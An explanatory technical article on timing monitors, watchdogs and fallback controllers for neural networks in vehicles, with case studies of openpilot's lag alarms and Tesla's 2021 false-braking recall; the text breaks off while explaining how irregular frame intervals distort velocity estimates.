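# Runtime monitoring of neural inference timing and fallback in safety-critical controllers

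## Deadlines, monitors and fallback controllers: the background

Runtime monitoring means checking a program while it runs, in addition to testing it beforehand. In cars, aircraft and robots, the program is now often a neural network, a learned function that turns a camera image, for instance, into a list of nearby vehicles or a steering command. Its output can be wrong or too late. Buttazzo (2024), in *Bridging AI with Real-Time Systems*, gives the two failures equal weight for a self-driving car in city traffic, since even a correct prediction can cause a failure if it arrives too late to act on. Engineers therefore put monitors around the network and keep a simpler controller in reserve. How well this works depends on a few quantities that all appear in a single cycle of the control loop.

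### One control cycle and its time budget

In an illustrative example, a car's camera delivers 20 images a second, so a new cycle starts every 50 milliseconds (ms). The camera takes 10 ms to expose and transfer an image, the network takes 25 ms to process it, the controller takes 2 ms to compute a command, and the brakes or steering motor take 3 ms to begin acting. The total is 40 ms, which leaves 10 ms to spare in each cycle.

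The network's inference time, 25 ms here, is how long it takes to turn one input into one output on a given computer. The deadline is the latest moment at which the output is still useful to the control loop. If the command must take effect before the next image arrives, the network's output must arrive within 45 ms of the exposure, which leaves at most 35 ms for inference. A deadline miss is a cycle in which the output has not arrived by the deadline.

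Many controllers respond to a missed deadline by repeating their last command, so the car acts on older sensor data. Data age is the time from the sensor's measurement to the moment the controller acts on it. In the example, it is 40 ms when a fresh command takes effect and 90 ms just before the next one replaces it. Each consecutive miss adds a full cycle, so with a delay *L* from measurement to action, a cycle time *T* and *m* consecutive misses, the data reach an age of *L* + (*m* + 1)*T*. Three misses give 240 ms, in which a car at 20 metres per second covers 4.8 metres. How many misses a loop can tolerate depends on the vehicle's dynamics and on how close it already is to an unsafe state.

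Inference time can be a small part of data age. *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) timed a camera-to-display pipeline using a light in front of the camera and a light sensor on the screen. In a conventional configuration, the whole path took 16.2 ms on average, of which the software accounted for 0.96 ms. A monitor that starts timing when the image reaches the computer would not have measured most of the delay.

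Jitter is variation in the interval between successive outputs. It matters because controllers often assume a fixed interval. A controller that estimates speed by dividing a change of position by 50 ms gets the speed wrong when the real interval was 70 ms. Sinha and colleagues use a closely related measure, the longest response time minus the shortest. If cycles start exactly *T* apart and this difference is *J*, the interval between successive outputs is between *T* − *J* and *T* + *J*.

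Worst-case execution time is an upper bound on how long a program can take on given hardware. Establishing it requires an argument that covers every possible run, but for neural networks on graphics processors engineers usually have only measurements. Liu, Wang and Shi (2022), in *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving*, describe the common practice of setting the deadline from the worst observed time instead. That time is not an upper bound, because a later run may be slower. In their measurements, the slowest run of LaneNet, a lane-detection network, took about 340 ms, while more than 95 per cent of its runs took less than 160 ms. A schedule built around the slowest run would therefore leave the processor idle for about half of nearly every time slot.

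### Why the same network takes different times

An ordinary trained network has a fixed set of layers and weights, so it does nearly the same arithmetic for an empty road as for a crowded one. Measurements of the network itself are consistent with this. Liu and colleagues ran several networks on 1,800 street images and found that the scene hardly affected the running time of YOLOv3, an object detector that proposes a fixed number of boxes per image.

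The time Faster R-CNN spent on post-processing, the code that cleans up the detector's results, had a correlation of 0.98 with the number of detected objects, against 0.43 for YOLOv3. Faster R-CNN first proposes candidate regions and then classifies them, and post-processing has more to do when there are more candidates. Tracking, which matches new detections to objects from earlier images, also has more to match in a busy street. So a large part of what engineers record as "inference time" is spent in conventional code around the network, and that code's running time carries information about the scene.

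Some designs vary how much computation a network does. Buttazzo describes a network split into stages, several of which end with a usable prediction, so that a scheduler can trade precision for time. In such an early-exit network the faster answer is less precise, whereas a monitor for lateness is built on the opposite assumption. The stages also let the scheduler interrupt the network at the boundaries between them. Accelerators normally run a network to completion, so an urgent job that arrives just after an unimportant one has to wait for it to finish.

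Sharing a computer with other programs makes a network's running time vary more, even when the input stays the same. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, running a second network on the same board raised the relative variation of YOLOv3's time (standard deviation divided by mean) from 2 to 15 per cent. Sinha and colleagues found a more extreme case when they ran five image-classification networks for 50,000 cycles each on a fast graphics processor, while other programs on the same machine wrote files and filled memory. The process that launched the networks had a processor core to itself. EfficientNet-B0 had a median time of 0.83 ms but a gap of 97.99 ms between its fastest and slowest cycle. The cause was a rare stall on the central processor, which has to start each cycle on the graphics processor and wait for it to finish. For the other four networks, the gap was between 1 and 2.2 ms.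 Moving the whole loop onto the graphics processor reduced the gap to less than 0.1 ms for all five.

That result comes from NVIDIA, which sells the hardware and the framework, but other work supports the diagnosis. *AEG* (2026) presents a framework that runs networks on an accelerator without an operating system in between. Its inference time varied by 0.03 per cent, compared with 0.63 per cent for a standard toolkit. The two configurations also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement, if any, comes from removing the operating system. On many embedded chips, the central processor, graphics processor and sensors also compete for the same memory channels. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026), a survey of large models on robots and vehicles, lists this competition among the main obstacles to predictable timing.

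Heat takes longer to affect inference timing. *Seeing at the Edge* (2026) tested a vision-language model (a network that answers in text about images) on the main processor of a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer. The processor reached its temperature limit after 14 to 17 minutes and lowered its clock speed, so a ten-minute acceptance test would have ended before the slowdown. By the end of the session, the model's output rate had fallen by about 24 per cent. The rate stayed flat on a separate neural accelerator.

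### What a watchdog checks

A watchdog, in its simplest form, is a hardware timer that restarts a computer unless the software resets the timer in time. Modern vehicles use a more elaborate version, and the standard example comes from AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that publishes common standards for vehicle software. In AUTOSAR's *Specification of Watchdog Manager* (2020), programmers place checkpoints in their code, and each checkpoint sends a report when the program reaches it. In the car above, natural checkpoints would be "image received", "inference finished" and "command sent". The watchdog manager applies up to three tests to the reports:

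- Alive supervision counts how often a checkpoint reports within a set period and compares the count with a minimum and a maximum.
- Deadline supervision measures the time between two checkpoints and compares it with configured limits.
- Logical supervision compares the order of the reports with the orders that the programmers allowed.

The current AUTOSAR *Requirements on Health Monitoring* (2025) keep all three. They require deadline supervision to also detect when the second checkpoint never reports, and they add health-status supervision, which covers indicators such as supply voltage or the result of a memory test. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Platform Health Management* (2025) traces this monitoring to a requirement in the 2018 edition of ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. Outside AUTOSAR, Eclipse S-CORE's *Health Monitor*, part of an open-source software platform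 for vehicles, offers the same three tests and is itself under alive supervision by another component.

The tests detect failures at very different speeds. AUTOSAR lets engineers configure tolerances because a single failed alive check need not trigger a reaction. Suppose alive supervision expects exactly ten reports every 500 ms and tolerates two failed periods. If the network's process hangs, alive supervision raises the alarm at the end of the third failed period, between 1 and 1.5 seconds later. Deadline supervision on the same process can raise an alarm at the first missed deadline, within about 50 ms of the last good output. Both settings are legitimate, and a system description that mentions only "a watchdog" does not specify which one the vehicle uses.

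Reactions range from notifying the affected component, through shutting down one part of the software, to restarting the whole processor. The design also covers a failure of the manager itself. The manager must keep renewing a counter that a separate driver counts down. If the counter reaches zero, the driver stops resetting the hardware timer, which then restarts the computer. AUTOSAR notes that this leaves a gap, because a manager with corrupted memory may keep renewing the counter after its checks have become meaningless. A restart also leaves the vehicle without that computer until it finishes, so something else must control the car if it is moving.

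All three tests check only whether and when code runs. A network that reports an empty road every 50 ms, on time and in the right order, passes them even if a lorry is in front of the car. It therefore helps to separate monitors by what they check. A timing monitor checks whether outputs arrive, how late and how regularly, but not whether their content is correct. A behaviour monitor checks the network's inputs, internal activations or outputs for signs that the output is wrong. A health monitor checks the computer and its processes: memory, temperature, crashes and communication. AUTOSAR uses "health monitoring" more broadly, to include the timing tests.

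### The Simplex architecture

Monitors only help if something better can take over. The standard arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute in the 1990s. They designed it so that engineers could install new control software in a running plant without endangering the plant if the software was faulty. The architecture has an unverified high-performance controller, a fallback controller that engineers have verified for a stated range of conditions, and a decision module that selects which one drives the system. Only the fallback controller, the decision module, and the hardware and software they run on need to be trustworthy.

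The same idea applies directly to learned components. In *A Safe, Secure, and Predictable Software Architecture for Deep Learning*, Biondi, Nesti and colleagues run the neural controllers on an ordinary operating system and the fallback on a small real-time one, and give only the latter access to the actuators. Their decision logic relies on a "functional monitor", a behaviour monitor that checks whether the network's command could be dangerous and includes a watchdog for late or missing outputs. A separate health monitor looks for crashes. Either monitor can trigger the fallback alone, and the two are meant to detect different classes of fault by unrelated methods. The researchers consider checking the content of commands perhaps the hardest part of the design. The watchdog is simpler, but it needs a sensible deadline.

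The more recent *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the scheme, using a Simplex layer as the final safeguard for vehicles and robots that run large pretrained models. It also proposes that each neural component have a written contract, with latency bounds among its assumptions and response times among the properties the component should meet. A timing monitor would then check one clause of the contract.

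To determine when the decision module should switch, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes states that are acceptable now from states from which the system can stay acceptable. A car two feet from a wall and approaching it at 100 miles per hour has not crashed yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. The recoverable set (the paper's "safe set") contains the states from which the fallback controller can keep the system safe. Formally, a state *x* is recoverable if φ(*t*; *x*), the state reached from *x* after *t* seconds under the fallback, violates no safety constraint for any *t* ≥ 0. For a car at speed *v* and distance *d* from a wall, with maximum braking *a*, this condition reduces to *v*² ≤ 2*ad*.

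Engineers can describe the set of safe states in advance with a formula, such as an ellipsoid, or have the computer simulate the fallback's manoeuvre from the current state each time. A formula is quick to evaluate but tends to exclude many states that are safe. Simulation handles complicated vehicles better, but it takes more computing time, and its predictions become more sensitive to noise the further ahead they reach.

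Neither method requires knowledge of the high-performance controller, which can even be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 student pilot who lost consciousness in a hard turn in May 2016. The aircraft dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the terrain.

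A decision module needs a separate rule for returning control to the network. If it uses one threshold for both directions, it will switch back and forth when the network's timing hovers around the limit, and Biondi and colleagues warn that frequent switching can make the system unstable. They propose hysteresis, a stricter condition for giving control back than for taking it away. For example, one late output might be enough to remove the network, while reinstating it might take forty on-time outputs in a row. Hobbs and colleagues make a related distinction between latched systems, which stay with the fallback until a specified release condition holds, and unlatched ones, which return control as soon as the state is back inside the safe set. The unlatched rule seems a poor choice for timing faults, since a car can be in a safe position while its network is still not responding.

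### The inequality every fallback must satisfy

A verified fallback is worth nothing if it starts too late. From the moment the fault occurs, the following must hold:

*t*(detection) + *t*(switching) + *t*(first response) < *t*(left in the recoverable set)

The first response is the time until the fallback's command has a physical effect. The right-hand side is the time until the system leaves the recoverable set while the faulty controller is still active.

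Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards an obstacle 35 metres away, and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, when its network hangs. Stopping takes 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres, which leaves 10 metres, or 0.5 seconds at constant speed, before braking must begin. A deadline monitor that waits for five misses in a row takes 250 ms. Switching takes another 40 ms and brake pressure takes 150 ms to build, so the total is 440 ms, just within the 500 ms available. The tolerant alive supervision described earlier takes 1 to 1.5 seconds, which is too slow.

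The margin also depends on what the car does in the meantime. If the last command was to accelerate at 3 metres per second squared and the controller keeps repeating it, the time left shrinks from 500 to about 350 ms, and the same 440 ms no longer fit. Old data reduce the margin further, because at constant speed a distance reading that is 90 ms old leaves the car 90 ms less than the decision module calculates.

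Earlier detection makes a crash easier to avoid and can also leave the fallback with more options. Biondi and colleagues point out that after a late detection the fallback may only be able to bring the system to a safe stop, whereas after an early one it may be able to continue the task in a reduced form. To detect problems earlier, they propose an optional simulator that runs ahead of the real vehicle. However, a decision module that switches to the fallback at the slightest irregularity gives up the performance the network was installed to provide.

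ISO 26262 defines a similar quantity, the fault-tolerant time interval, as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. Detection and reaction together have to fit inside it. The interval resembles the right-hand side of the inequality, but it ends at the hazardous event rather than at the last moment when the fallback can still prevent it. In the example, the car reaches the obstacle after 35/20 = 1.75 seconds if nobody intervenes, but full braking must start within 0.5 seconds to prevent the collision. If an engineer allowed the whole 1.75 seconds for switching, the car would hit the obstacle even if the fallback worked correctly.

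### Late outputs and bad outputs

So far a late output has been a hazard in its own right. A more ambitious hope is that unusual timing also reveals that the content has become worse, in which case a cheap clock could do part of the work of an expensive behaviour monitor. To test this, one has to judge each output against the input from which the network computed it. Otherwise every late output counts as bad simply because the world has moved on, and the question answers itself. (The phrase "timing anomaly" does not help here, because in worst-case execution time analysis it means something else: a case in which a locally faster step, such as finding data in fast memory, makes the whole program slower.)

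Each output then falls into one of four cells, with *a* to *d* standing for the number of outputs in each.

| | Good for its input | Bad for its input |
|---|---|---|
| **On time** | *a*: normal operation | *b*: no timing alarm; only a behaviour monitor can help |
| **Late** | *c*: timing alarm; the answer is right but old | *d*: timing alarm; the answer is old and wrong |

If the monitor raises an alarm for every late output and no others, two probabilities measure how reliably lateness indicates a bad output. The alarm's sensitivity, *d*/(*b* + *d*), is the share of bad outputs that come with an alarm, and its precision, *d*/(*c* + *d*), is the share of alarms that come with a bad output.

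The sensitivity and precision of a lateness alarm need to be compared with a baseline. Suppose that out of 100,000 outputs, 1,000 are bad and 2,000 are late, and that lateness is independent of quality. About 20 outputs will then be both bad and late. Sensitivity is 2 per cent and precision is 1 per cent, the same as the overall rates of late and bad outputs, so the alarm gives no information about quality. Now suppose that a common cause makes 500 of the bad outputs late, while the total number of late outputs stays at 2,000. Sensitivity rises to 50 per cent and precision to 25 per cent. Lateness is now associated with bad outputs, but three out of four alarms are still for good outputs, and the absence of an alarm only lowers the chance of a bad output from 1 per cent to about 0.5 per cent.

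Timing indicates whether the output is reliable only if the same cause delays the network and degrades its output. A failing computer might do both, as might hostile inputs designed to overload the post-processing. Ordinary load often slows the network without degrading its output much. In *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026), a network on a busy central processor became several times slower while its accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

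The association can also run the other way. Liu and colleagues added artificial rain to their street images and timed two of the networks again. At the heaviest setting, Faster R-CNN's mean time fell from 320.7 to 309.1 ms and that of PINet, a lane detector, fell from 228.9 to 190.4 ms, because both found fewer candidates to process. Liu and colleagues did not report accuracy for this test, but the rain was added to the same photographs, so the cars and lane markings were still there and fewer detections most likely meant more misses. A monitor for lateness would not have raised an alarm. One that also reacted to unusually fast outputs would have had to detect a shift of 12 ms in Faster R-CNN, whose time already varied by more than 100 ms in dry conditions.

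## openpilot: lag alarms in a driver-assistance system on the road

The company comma.ai sells a small device that mounts behind a car's windscreen and drives the car while a person supervises. Its software, openpilot, is open source, so anyone can read its rules for raising timing alarms. In 2022 the company also published how often those alarms went off on the road.

openpilot combines adaptive cruise control, which holds a speed and a distance to the car ahead, with automatic lane centring. It works on several hundred models of ordinary cars. It is a "level 2" system in the industry's scale of driving automation, which means that the driver must watch the road the whole time and remains responsible. When openpilot gives up control, the driver is the fallback.

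### A 50-millisecond window with three users

The driving network uses images from the road-facing cameras to predict a path, the lane lines and the cars ahead. It runs 20 times a second, so each cycle lasts 50 ms, as in the example car above. The network shares the graphics processor with the program that processes raw camera data and the one that draws the screen, and all three have to finish within those 50 ms.

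That became a practical problem in 2022, when comma.ai introduced a larger network that reads a narrow and a wide camera view together. To save time, its engineers cut the network's running time by a few milliseconds, sped up the conversion of raw sensor data and removed an unnecessary copy of each image from the screen program. They also lowered the graphics processor's clock speed slightly, which saves power but slows processing.

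When one road camera image is lost, openpilot's network process skips two outputs. Its automatic test, which Qodo's *Testing Modeld Vision Processing Framework in openpilot* reproduces, uses about 50 artificial images and withholds roughly one in ten at random. The test passes only if the network publishes nothing for a missing image or the one after it, because the process should run only on consecutive road images. If image 7 goes missing, outputs 7 and 8 are skipped, even if the wide camera delivered its image on time, and the gap between outputs grows from 50 to 150 ms. With the 40 ms delay of the example car, data age would reach 190 ms before a fresh command took effect.

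The rule probably exists because the network judges motion from a sequence of images and learned to do so from evenly spaced ones. An uneven sequence could make it misjudge speed. When such a timing fault occurs, openpilot withholds the output, which might be wrong, and a timing monitor can detect that it is missing.

According to the 2025 release notes, *openpilot 0.9.9*, the network still runs 20 times a second but now receives inputs sampled at 5 images a second, to match how comma.ai trained it. The deadline for each output is therefore unchanged, but the images used to produce it are further apart in time.

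The same release added a program that estimates each car's steering delay, which is the time from processing an image to reaching the sideways acceleration that openpilot requested. This delay differs between car models and even between cars of the same model, so two cars with identical inference times can have different amounts of time to spare. A fixed limit on inference time does not account for this difference. In release 0.9.9, the estimator ran only for validation and did not influence the steering.

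### What sets off an alarm

openpilot's published code lists several dozen conditions that can interrupt a drive. The definitions described here date from 2024, around version 0.9.7. Three groups of them concern timing.

"Driving Model Lagging" appears when the network has dropped more than 20 per cent of the camera images because it could not process them fast enough. The driver also sees the current percentage. This alarm suits a network that stays slow, for example because the processor is hot. It is a poor detector of a network that has stopped, because the percentage is sent in the network's own output messages, which stop too.

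openpilot consists of many separate processes that send one another messages at fixed rates. Its communication alarms go off if a process has crashed, if a message has been missing for ten times its regular interval, or if the average interval is more than 10 per cent too long. For the driving network, ten intervals are 500 ms. The average-interval rule resembles AUTOSAR's alive supervision, and the ten-interval rule is a lenient form of deadline supervision.

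"Controls Lagging" concerns the separate process that turns the network's plan into steering and speed commands. That process can run on time while the network is late, because it can keep using the last plan it received, and it can also fall behind when the network is on time. With separate alarms, an engineer can at least tell which of the two happened.

Taken at face value, the thresholds imply that the communication alarm should go off long before the share of dropped images reaches 20 per cent, provided that both figures cover the same period. If isolated images go missing and each one removes two outputs, losing 4.5 per cent of the images lengthens the average interval between outputs by 10 per cent, since 1/(1 − 2 × 0.045) is about 1.1. That is enough to set off the communication alarm. If the images go missing in long runs, each extra loss removes only one output, and a loss of about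 9 per cent has the same effect. The difference is larger still for short stalls if the lag alarm averages over a longer period than the communication alarm. A one-second stall loses 20 images, which is only 10 per cent of the images in a ten-second window.

One alarm in the same list monitors the network's behaviour rather than its timing. The network predicts the car's speed as well as its path, and if it is very uncertain of that speed while the car is moving, openpilot raises an alarm labelled "Posenet Speed Invalid". Such uncertainty usually means that the network has trouble interpreting the scene. The check is simple and rather clever, since the wheels supply an independent measurement of the speed, and the alert displays the difference between the measured and predicted speeds. The developers call the check a heuristic in the code comments, which seems right, because a network can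 be sure of the car's speed and still overlook a stationary lorry.

openpilot also warns the driver when the car goes faster than most cars in the training data. That check looks at neither timing nor the network's output. It tests whether the car is still in conditions for which the network had examples.

The health monitors cover temperature, memory, storage and the cooling fan. Overheating and low memory can end a drive. High processor load only prevents the driver from switching openpilot on, because the developers have disabled the line of code that would let it interrupt a drive. They evidently did not consider high load a good enough reason to hand a moving car back to its driver.

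### Three seconds to clear

Lag and communication alarms lead to what comma.ai calls a soft disable. Take a network that hangs while the car travels at 20 metres per second:

1. For the first 500 ms nothing happens, because the communication alarm waits for ten missing messages. The car covers 10 metres.
2. The alarm goes off. The screen shows "TAKE CONTROL IMMEDIATELY" with the reason underneath, and a moderate warning sounds. openpilot stays engaged, and a three-second countdown starts.
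3. If the condition clears within the three seconds, openpilot carries on driving.
4. If it does not, the alert changes in the last half second to its most urgent form, with a harsher sound.
5. At the end of the countdown openpilot disengages. By then 3.5 seconds have passed since the last output, and the car has covered 70 metres.

More serious faults, such as the loss of the connection to the car's own electronics, skip the countdown and cause an immediate disable.

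After a disengagement, the driver has to switch openpilot on again, and cannot do so while the alarm condition persists. In the terms of the previous section, this is a latched design. If the condition clears during the countdown, however, openpilot keeps control, and the company's description mentions no minimum time for which the condition must stay clear. A network whose timing hovers around a threshold could therefore trigger repeated alerts without openpilot ever disengaging.

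The countdown makes sense only if the driver reacts to the first alert. In the earlier example, with an obstacle 35 metres ahead, braking had to begin within 0.5 seconds, and openpilot's communication alarm would not sound until that time had passed. openpilot's safety argument depends on an attentive driver seeing the obstacle and braking without waiting for the alarm.

### The panda and the driver

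A separate microcontroller, which comma.ai calls the panda, sits between openpilot's main computer and the car. Every command must pass through it to reach the CAN bus, the network that connects a car's control units. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, a post on the company's blog, describes a single variable in the panda, "controls allowed", that determines whether commands may pass. Turning on cruise control sets this variable, and cancelling cruise control or touching the brake pedal clears it at once, whatever the main computer is doing. The panda also limits how strongly and how quickly openpilot may steer, brake or accelerate.

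According to the current *Safety* page of comma.ai's documentation, a car using the maximum permitted steering takes 0.9 seconds to move one metre sideways. Engineers usually try to shorten the left-hand side of the switching inequality, the time for detection and response. The panda instead lengthens the right-hand side by restricting the car's movements so that a person has time to intervene. It does this without any information about what the network is computing or whether it is late.

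On this basis *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* claims that none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network. For one class of failure the claim is convincing. If the network suddenly produces an absurd steering command, the panda limits it, and the driver can override it. Because the limits also apply to on-time commands with wrong content, they help in cases that no timing alarm would detect. (They are less help against braking for no reason, the subject of Tesla's October 2021 recall, since a following car may have less time to react than the driver.)

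The claim is weaker for failures to act. The same explanation states that in a level 2 system "doing nothing is always a safe option", and warns drivers never to rely on the car to take or maintain an action. Doing nothing is safe only if someone else is controlling the car. A car travelling at 20 metres per second around a bend with a radius of 250 metres needs a sideways acceleration of 20²/250 = 1.6 metres per second squared to stay in its lane. If the steering went straight at once, the car would be a metre off its line after about 1.1 seconds. The panda cannot prevent this, because it has no controller of its own. It resembles the decision module of a Simplex architecture without the verified fallback.

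openpilot's fallback is the driver, whom no one can verify for a stated range of conditions, so comma.ai monitors the driver as well. A camera tracks the driver's face, and the software's alerts escalate from a discreet "Pay Attention" to an order to disengage. A driver who has been distracted too often cannot switch openpilot on again. The *Safety* page also acknowledges that an alert driver is "necessary, but not sufficient".

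The panda's limits do not depend on any neural network, but the evidence that the driver is paying attention does, because the driver monitor is itself a network. It has had faults that monitoring its timing could not reveal. In 2022 comma.ai found a 60 per cent discrepancy between the rate of distraction alerts on the road and the rate predicted by its offline tests. The company had validated the network on ordinary computers, but the device in the car ran it on a signal processor with 8-bit arithmetic, which introduced substantial errors. A bug in the training code had left some layers unprepared for the lower precision. The company fixed the bug and adjusted the network's outputs to suit the processor.

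Some cars, such as Teslas, also keep their factory automatic emergency braking while openpilot drives, according to the notes for release 0.9.9. If both the network and the driver fail, this system could brake for obstacles it recognises, but it could not steer the car through the bend.

### Counts from the road

comma.ai's figures for release 0.8.12 cover 40,189 hours in which openpilot was engaged: 30,274 on an older device, the comma two, and 9,915 on its successor, the comma three. The company published them in 2022 and followed them with figures for release 0.8.13. They describe hardware and networks that it has since replaced.

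| Event | 0.8.12, comma two (30,274 hours) | 0.8.12, comma three (9,915 hours) | 0.8.13 (21,832 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving model lagging | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Communication issue | 163 | 97 | 469 |
| Controls mismatch | 105 | 47 | 152 |

The lagging-model alarm was very rare. At 72,000 inferences an hour, release 0.8.12 ran about 2.9 billion inferences and raised the alarm once. That alarm occurred on a comma three, but it does not show that the comma three was more prone to lag than the comma two. The comma three accounted for a quarter of the hours, so if both devices had the same underlying rate, a single event would fall on it about one time in four. One event in the comma three's 9,915 hours is compatible with a true rate anywhere between roughly one in 1,800 hours and one in 390,000.

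In the next release the rate was about 13 times higher, at one event in 3,119 hours. The seven events came from only five devices, so a few units may have had a fault of their own. Communication events were clustered in the same way, with 469 on 47 devices, or about ten per device. The fleet-wide average is a poor guide to the risk in any one car, since most cars will never have the problem while a few have it repeatedly.

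Communication events were far more common than lagging-model events in both releases. This is consistent with the overlap between the thresholds but is weak evidence for it, because any openpilot process can trigger a communication alarm and the counts do not separate alarms by process. Even an alarm with a precise name can have more than one cause. comma.ai split its "CAN error" alarm in two after finding that either a broken cable or lag in the process that communicates with the panda could trigger it.

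"Controls mismatch" means that openpilot and the panda have conflicting information about the car's state, so the panda blocks the commands. In release 0.8.12 this happened 152 times, about once every 264 hours, and each time openpilot was disabled immediately, with no countdown. The company attributed these events to bugs in the code for particular car models. In the following release, much of the total came from an error in the panda's own rules for Nissans. The panda, the trusted component, thus caused many more sudden handovers than the late network did. An evaluation of a decision module should count the module's own false alarms, although they are not a reason to do without one.

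According to comma.ai, most of the soft disables did not end in a disengagement, because the condition cleared within the three-second countdown. The countdown therefore spares drivers many interruptions. Nobody recorded whether the model's outputs were right, so it is unknown whether openpilot drove using bad outputs during the countdown.

For the same reason, we cannot tell from the counts whether lateness is a sign of bad output. They fill none of the four cells in the earlier table, because they include only lateness severe enough to trigger an alarm, do not divide it into good and bad outputs, and leave out bad outputs that arrived on time. The behaviour monitor would have allowed a partial comparison, but its alarm does not appear in the figures for either release, so we cannot check whether the network tended to be uncertain when it was late.

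comma.ai may have the material for a proper test. For each new network it now publishes reports that compare the predicted path with the one a human driver actually took. Sorting such comparisons by whether the output was late would be a start, although a human driver's path is only a rough standard of correctness and the late outputs would be few.

### How rare a false alarm has to be

A monitor that judges every output of a fast network must raise false alarms very rarely. At 72,000 inferences an hour, a monitor that wrongly raises an alarm for one inference in a million would produce 0.072 false alarms an hour, or about one every 14 hours. Someone who drives for an hour a day would get one about every two weeks. comma.ai's aim for openpilot 1.0 was 1,000 hours between unplanned disengagements. If every alarm disengaged the system, meeting that target would require no more than one false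 alarm in 72 million inferences, even if nothing else caused an unplanned disengagement.

The usual way to reduce false alarms is to wait for several late outputs in a row. If one output in a thousand is harmlessly late, an alarm at every late output would go off 72 times an hour. If late outputs were independent of each other, an alarm that required three in a row would go off about once every 13,900 hours.

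Real delays are not independent, because a busy or hot processor stays that way for a while. Suppose that one output in a thousand is still late, but that after one late output the next is late half the time. The alarm that waits for three late outputs in a row would then go off about nine times an hour. To get back to one false alarm in 14 hours, the monitor would have to wait for ten in a row, which takes half a second at 20 outputs a second. openpilot's limit of ten missing messages is of the same order, though comma.ai has not published a calculation like this to explain it.

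The three-second countdown prevents further interruption if the network recovers in time, but a driver whose network recovers after one second has already read an order to take control immediately. In a system with a verified fallback controller, a false alarm reduces performance somewhat but doesn't make the fallback less effective the next time. A driver who has seen the same order a dozen times for no visible reason may respond more slowly to the next one.

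## Tesla's October 2021 recall: irregular inference and false braking

In October 2021 Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars because some of their neural networks could run irregularly and make the cars brake when no collision was imminent. Tesla itself connected the irregular running with wrong outputs, whereas comma.ai's alarm counts could not link lateness to bad outputs. The main evidence is Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), which devotes one paragraph to the cause. Manufacturers use this form to report safety defects to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

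### From release to recall

Late on Saturday 23 October, Tesla sent firmware 2021.36.5.2 to owners testing "Full Self-Driving (Beta)", its most advanced driver-assistance software. The release introduced a "communication disconnect" between two onboard chips, one of which had been asleep to save power. The disconnect occurred when a car woke from Sentry Mode, in which a parked car watches its surroundings, or from Summon Standby Mode, which keeps a parked car ready to drive to its owner.

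According to Tesla, the video networks on that chip could then run "less consistently than expected". This could produce negative velocities for other vehicles, which could trigger false forward-collision warnings and automatic emergency braking.

Tesla received customers' reports on Sunday morning. Some drivers experienced constant emergency braking even at a safe distance from the car ahead, according to The Drive's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 12,000 Cars After Faulty FSD Beta Update*. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update for cars that had not yet installed it. On affected cars, it switched off collision warnings and emergency braking, restored earlier software, or did both. By the evening, its engineers could reproduce the fault at will and had written a fix. They tested it overnight and began sending it out on Monday 25 October, switching the two functions back on in cars that had installed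 it. On Tuesday, Tesla decided to issue a recall.

The filing of 29 October covers 11,704 vehicles, of which all but 17 already had the corrected firmware. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries. In an amended filing dated 22 December, Tesla raised the number of vehicles to 11,728 and added that it had received 39 customer reports that were or might be related. That is about one report per 300 vehicles, but it is not a failure rate, because some cars may never have woken from the relevant modes while they had the faulty firmware, and some drivers may not have reported what happened.

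Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote on the Sunday that internal testing could not cover every hardware configuration in all conditions (NDTV, 2021). That is true of any complex product, but it only partly explains this fault. Tesla reproduced the fault reliably within a day, so testers would probably have found it by waking a car from Sentry Mode and then driving it in traffic.

### What remains undisclosed

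Tesla does not explain how running the networks inconsistently led to negative velocities. "Less consistently" most naturally means that the networks ran at uneven intervals or skipped cycles, but the filing contains no frame rates, delays or logs. Tesla also does not define a negative velocity, which could mean that another vehicle seemed to be getting closer or seemed to be reversing along the road.

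Neither Tesla nor NHTSA appears to have published a fuller explanation since. The December amendment repeats the paragraph on the cause word for word. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Correct False FCWs or AEBs* (2021), a bulletin for its workshops, only tells technicians to check the firmware version and update it if necessary.

In February 2022 NHTSA opened a broader inquiry into unexpected braking, covering 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars. In *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024), NHTSA asked Tesla for data on incidents that included false collision warnings and unnecessary emergency braking. Tesla's reply does not appear to be public. NHTSA closed the inquiry in June 2026 without requiring any action. Its closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2026), mentions the recall only as one of several public events that coincided with complaints. The summary also distinguishes the braking under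 investigation, which occurred while cruise control or driver assistance was on, from emergency braking. The many complaints about "phantom braking" are therefore not evidence about irregular inference.

### How a wrong interval produces a false speed

Tesla's video networks, like openpilot's, judge motion from a sequence of images. *Tesla AI Day* (2021), a summary of a presentation the company gave earlier that year, describes cameras that deliver 36 images a second. In this design, a queue stores what the network has extracted from the images, and it does so at regular intervals, for example every 27 ms. A video module then combines the stored information with the car's own speed and acceleration.

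The simplest way to calculate speed shows how irregular intervals could mislead such a network. *Robust and Accurate Object Velocity Detection by Stereo Camera for Autonomous Driving* (2020) uses the formula

*V* = (*D*ₜ − *D*ₜ₋₁) / Δ*t*

where *D*ₜ is the distance to the object in the latest image, *D*ₜ₋₁ the distance in the image before, and Δ*t* the time between them. An approaching object has a negative velocity.

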